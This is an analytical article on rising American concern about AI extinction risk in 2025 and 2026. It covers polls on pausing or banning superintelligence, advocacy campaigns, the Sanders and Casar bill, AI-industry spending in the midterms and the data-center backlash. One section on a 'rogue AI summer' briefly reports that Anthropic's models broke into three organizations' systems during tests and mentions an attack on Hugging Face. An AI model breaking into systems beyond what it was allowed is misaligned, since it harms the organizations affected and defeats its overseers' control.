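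People can list only three dangers, so they may also name AI more often when another danger fades. Rethink Priorities noticed that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, seemed the most likely to name AI, possibly because they rarely used one of their three answers on climate change. The Observatory's series began while Covid was still fresh in people's minds, and some people who would have written "pandemic" in 2022 may since have written "AI" instead. Rethink Priorities also suggested that some people think of AI but leave it out because it sounds silly. If so, part of the increase comes from people who were already worried about AI and are no longer embarrassed to say so.

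### Unease came first

General unease about AI rose earlier. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's release, and was 50% in June 2025.

By contrast, the share who named AI as a possible cause of extinction doubled between April 2023 and December 2025. Many Americans seem to have become uneasy about AI first and connected it with extinction later, if at all.

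Other worries were growing too. In September 2026 the Associated Press found that about two thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. About 60% of voters wanted limits on new data centers, the large buildings full of computers that AI companies need, though some of them may never have thought about superintelligence.

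### The polls of September 2026

By that September AI was constantly in the news, and several organizations polled Americans about it. The best-known finding came from Politico, which hired the London firm Public First (not the American political fund of the same name) to question 2,064 adults. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. The exact figure was 63%, with 26% calling the risk moderate, 20% calling it significant and 17% considering the outcome almost certain. Without the "moderate" group, the total is 37%, which is close to the Observatory's figure for people who name AI unprompted.

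The polls differed most on what people wanted done. Common Dreams reported that the progressive firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* covers the broadcaster's own poll, and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette.

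| Pollster | When | What people were choosing between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Published September 9 | Supporting or opposing a temporary pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Politico | September 13 to 15 | A pause, because AI is "good enough", or further development for its benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| CBS News | Published September 18 | How fast AI should develop | Most would slow it but not stop it |
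| Bryson Gillette | Late September | Whether companies should build superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

The apparent 20-point fall in support for a pause within a week reflects differences between the poll questions, not a change in opinion. Data for Progress described a proposal and asked whether people supported it, and people tend to approve of a plan that sounds cautious. Politico also included an opposing argument, that more advanced AI could bring large benefits. When a poll offers slowing down as an option, as the CBS News poll did, people can express their worry without giving up those benefits. Someone could sincerely support the Sanders and Casar plan and also prefer a slowdown to a stop.

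A poll's sponsor can also affect the result, because an organization with a view on the answer can choose the most appealing description. Data for Progress tested a bill by two progressives, but 63% of Republicans also supported the plan. Politico found lower support across party lines, with 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters in favor of a pause. All four polls suggest that Americans want more restraint, but their results differ on whether a majority would choose a full stop after hearing its drawbacks.

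After the December 2025 survey, Otto Barten of the Observatory wrote that a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely. Nine months later, most voters told pollsters they would ban superintelligence. Opinion may have moved quickly, or a majority may have already existed that earlier polls missed because they didn't ask the right question. Seven in ten American voters had agreed with the CAIS statement on extinction risk in July 2023.

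### The rogue agents and Amodei's essay

The Observatory guesses that awareness rose in 2026 because of faster progress in AI and what it calls the "rogue AI summer". The attack on Hugging Face came in July, and at the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during badly configured tests.

The timing fits, and a break-in by an AI system could make people think of AI when a pollster asks about extinction. But most participants in the focus groups that Engagious held in August had never heard of the Hugging Face attack, which is a reason to doubt this explanation. People could still have picked up a vaguer impression that AI was getting out of control. The incidents also cannot explain the nine-point rise before December 2025. A pollster could test the Observatory's guess by asking people which of the summer's events they had heard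 of, then checking whether those who knew about them were more likely to name AI than similar people who did not.

On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Politico's pollsters began work the next day, so their respondents may have heard three of the most powerful men in AI say the technology should slow down.

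Amodei's essay does not explain the largest majority, though, because Data for Progress published that result three days before the essay appeared. The poll also came out only one day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, too soon for his warning to have affected it much. Nobody asked the same question just before and just after the essay, so its effect on the public is unknown.

When Politico asked about AI leaders who say the technology could kill everyone, about half of respondents thought the leaders believe it, and 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful. So only a minority accept the argument critics made in 2023 that such warnings are marketing. This makes it more plausible that the warnings had some influence, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to think its makers are sincere.

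### What the campaigns can claim

The Observatory found that public awareness of extinction risk rose only three points between April 2023 and April 2024, the smallest rise in the series, even though the CAIS sentence was published during that year. This suggests that open letters from experts were not the main way to make the public aware of the risk. Such arguments may take years to reach people who don't read about technology, but the letters did not quickly raise awareness much.

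The campaigners have a better claim to have moved opinion between April 2024 and December 2025. Awareness rose from 15% to 24% while general concern about AI was flat, so something seems to have drawn attention to extinction in particular. No incident as dramatic as the one in July 2026 had yet occurred. During this period, Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, FLI collected signatures for a ban, and advocacy groups began paying video creators. But AI models also became far more capable, and many more people used them.

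Direct contact with campaign material was probably not enough to produce the whole rise, by a rough calculation. A rise of 27 points since 2022 would represent about 70 million American adults. The two videos that ControlAI sponsored and Drew Spartz's video about an AI that might commit murder drew about 13 million views in total. If every view came from a different American adult, and four in ten of those viewers began to name AI and kept doing so, the three videos would account for about two of the 27 points. Four in ten is the share who responded within minutes in the Observatory's 2022 study. These assumptions are generous, since many viewers live abroad and such effects often fade. Interviews, articles and conversations reached other people, but the whole rise would have required a few dozen successes, each as large as one of these videos.

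Campaigners can more plausibly claim they had a proposal ready when the public became alarmed. They had been calling for a ban on superintelligence for years before Sanders and Casar wrote one into a bill. They had also brought together politicians who agree on little else. On September 15, Sanders and Steve Bannon were the main speakers at the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington. Without the campaigns, voters would probably still have become worried about AI in 2026, but politicians might have offered them only rules on chatbots, jobs and data centers.

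### The Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on September 23, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as either AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or AI that could destroy or disempower humanity. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several AI company employees endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity".

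The bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. Companies could not train or modify such systems, or release new ones. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

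That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 order, low enough that GPT-4 had already passed it by outside estimates. The pause would therefore affect routine improvements to chatbots used by millions of people, as well as research on superintelligence. Leicht had warned advocates against such fixed demands, and the bill lets the new department change the threshold every year. It is hard to know how many of the 68% would support the plan if a pollster told them that their own chatbot might stop improving for a year or two.

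Cappelletti wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Both versions went to committee and were still there weeks later, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported that Sanders called AI "a national emergency" in a December speech and said he would reintroduce the bill in January.

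### More than $110 million for and against regulation

While advocates were trying to win over the public, two networks of political funds were trying to influence who was elected to the next Congress. The networks were Leading the Future and its rival, Public First, whose funders include Amodei and Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports their results.

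| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but this is weak evidence of its influence because many of them were running in safe seats and would probably have won without its support. The fund also backed people who do not share its views. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulation that the fund's donors opposed.

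The two networks fought most directly over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary in June, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. This was the industry side's clearest success.

The victory also lost Leading the Future some support. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Greg Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to the fund. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* dates his withdrawal to September. Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the fund's named donors, distanced himself from the fund in October.

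Both networks became less active as the election approached. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) connected the change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. According to Sledge's figures, as summarized in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Another possible reason for part of this shift is that Leading the Future thought money had more effect in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

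The industry's allies mostly lost when they took risks in November. Two committees connected to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to help Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated that crypto and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning. They had put $74.7 million into those losing campaigns and $28.3 million into winning ones. But Fairshake, the main crypto fund, spent $166 million according to NDTV Profit, about two thirds of White's total, so most of the money was not about AI.

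### What voters decided in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. They will have at least 259 seats in the House, to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped decide some of the main races.

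In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called the issue of data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor. Lau and colleagues describe the question as covering AI as well, while Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* mentions only data centers. Either way, the combined 56% is far more than the 6% of voters who named AI among their top two issues in Jain's poll.

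The two questions measure different things, because Jain's respondents had to choose AI over other issues, whereas a voter leaving a polling station could call five issues major. Salience may well have increased during 2026, but we can't tell from these numbers by how much. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, the price of gas, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most Republicans also opposed a data center in their own area but still voted Republican.

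Voters decided more directly on data centers themselves, approving 40 of 41 ballot measures that limited construction, according to *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, a Talking Points Memo article by survey researchers. In August the researchers had surveyed 1,000 Americans, and 65% opposed a data center in their community. They also asked people to explain their view in their own words.

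| Reason for opposing a local data center | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Noise, ugliness and other harm to daily life | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or its makers | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Only 13% mentioned AI itself, and some of those were thinking of the companies. Advocates would be wrong to describe most votes for the 40 measures as votes against superintelligence. After accounting for party and ideology, the researchers found that opponents of data centers were still more likely to support Democrats. They suggest that Republicans may have lost votes because of their ties to an unpopular industry. People who were angry with Trump may also have come to dislike data centers because he praised them.

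At least one candidate won after campaigning on something close to the safety movement's demand. William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, won a House seat in Michigan after calling for a pause on both AI models and data centers. He argued that even a 5% chance of an AI-assisted bioweapon, a dictatorship or a rogue AI wrecking the economy was too great. But he had built his campaign on a local fight over data centers and won in a very good year for Democrats, so his victory is weak evidence that a pause wins votes.

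### Popular support without a law

Trump's position has barely moved. He has dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", and in December 2025 he ordered the creation of a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In his later Executive Order 14409, he rejected what he called overly burdensome regulation and ruled out mandatory licenses for new models. A bill from Sanders and Casar would instead require federal approval before a company could release an advanced system.

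The administration has made some concessions, all voluntary for the companies. In late September Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an agreement on internal controls and outside audits, which he called morally binding. A few days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". It is meant to consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its main task is to keep the United States ahead. The companies promised to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have an independent committee meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report from early December, but they can't be fined if they break these promises.

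The new Congress will be friendlier to regulation, but its Democratic majorities are too small to act alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two thirds of both houses, which means about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted to override. Opponents can therefore stop a bill in either chamber or at the White House. This is one reason why a policy that most Republican voters support in polls can still fail to become law.

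Some Republicans are interested. In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies several areas where agreement is possible but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. States may act sooner, since Democrats gained full control of six more state governments. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

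In Washington, the leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and covers transparency, audits and incident reports. The original version would also have stopped states from adding their own requirements in those areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. She also wants companies to disclose when they use AI to build more powerful AI, and to submit to audits of that work. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the start of December. With or without them, the bill would let companies keep working toward superintelligence, which most voters in the September polls said they wanted to prevent.
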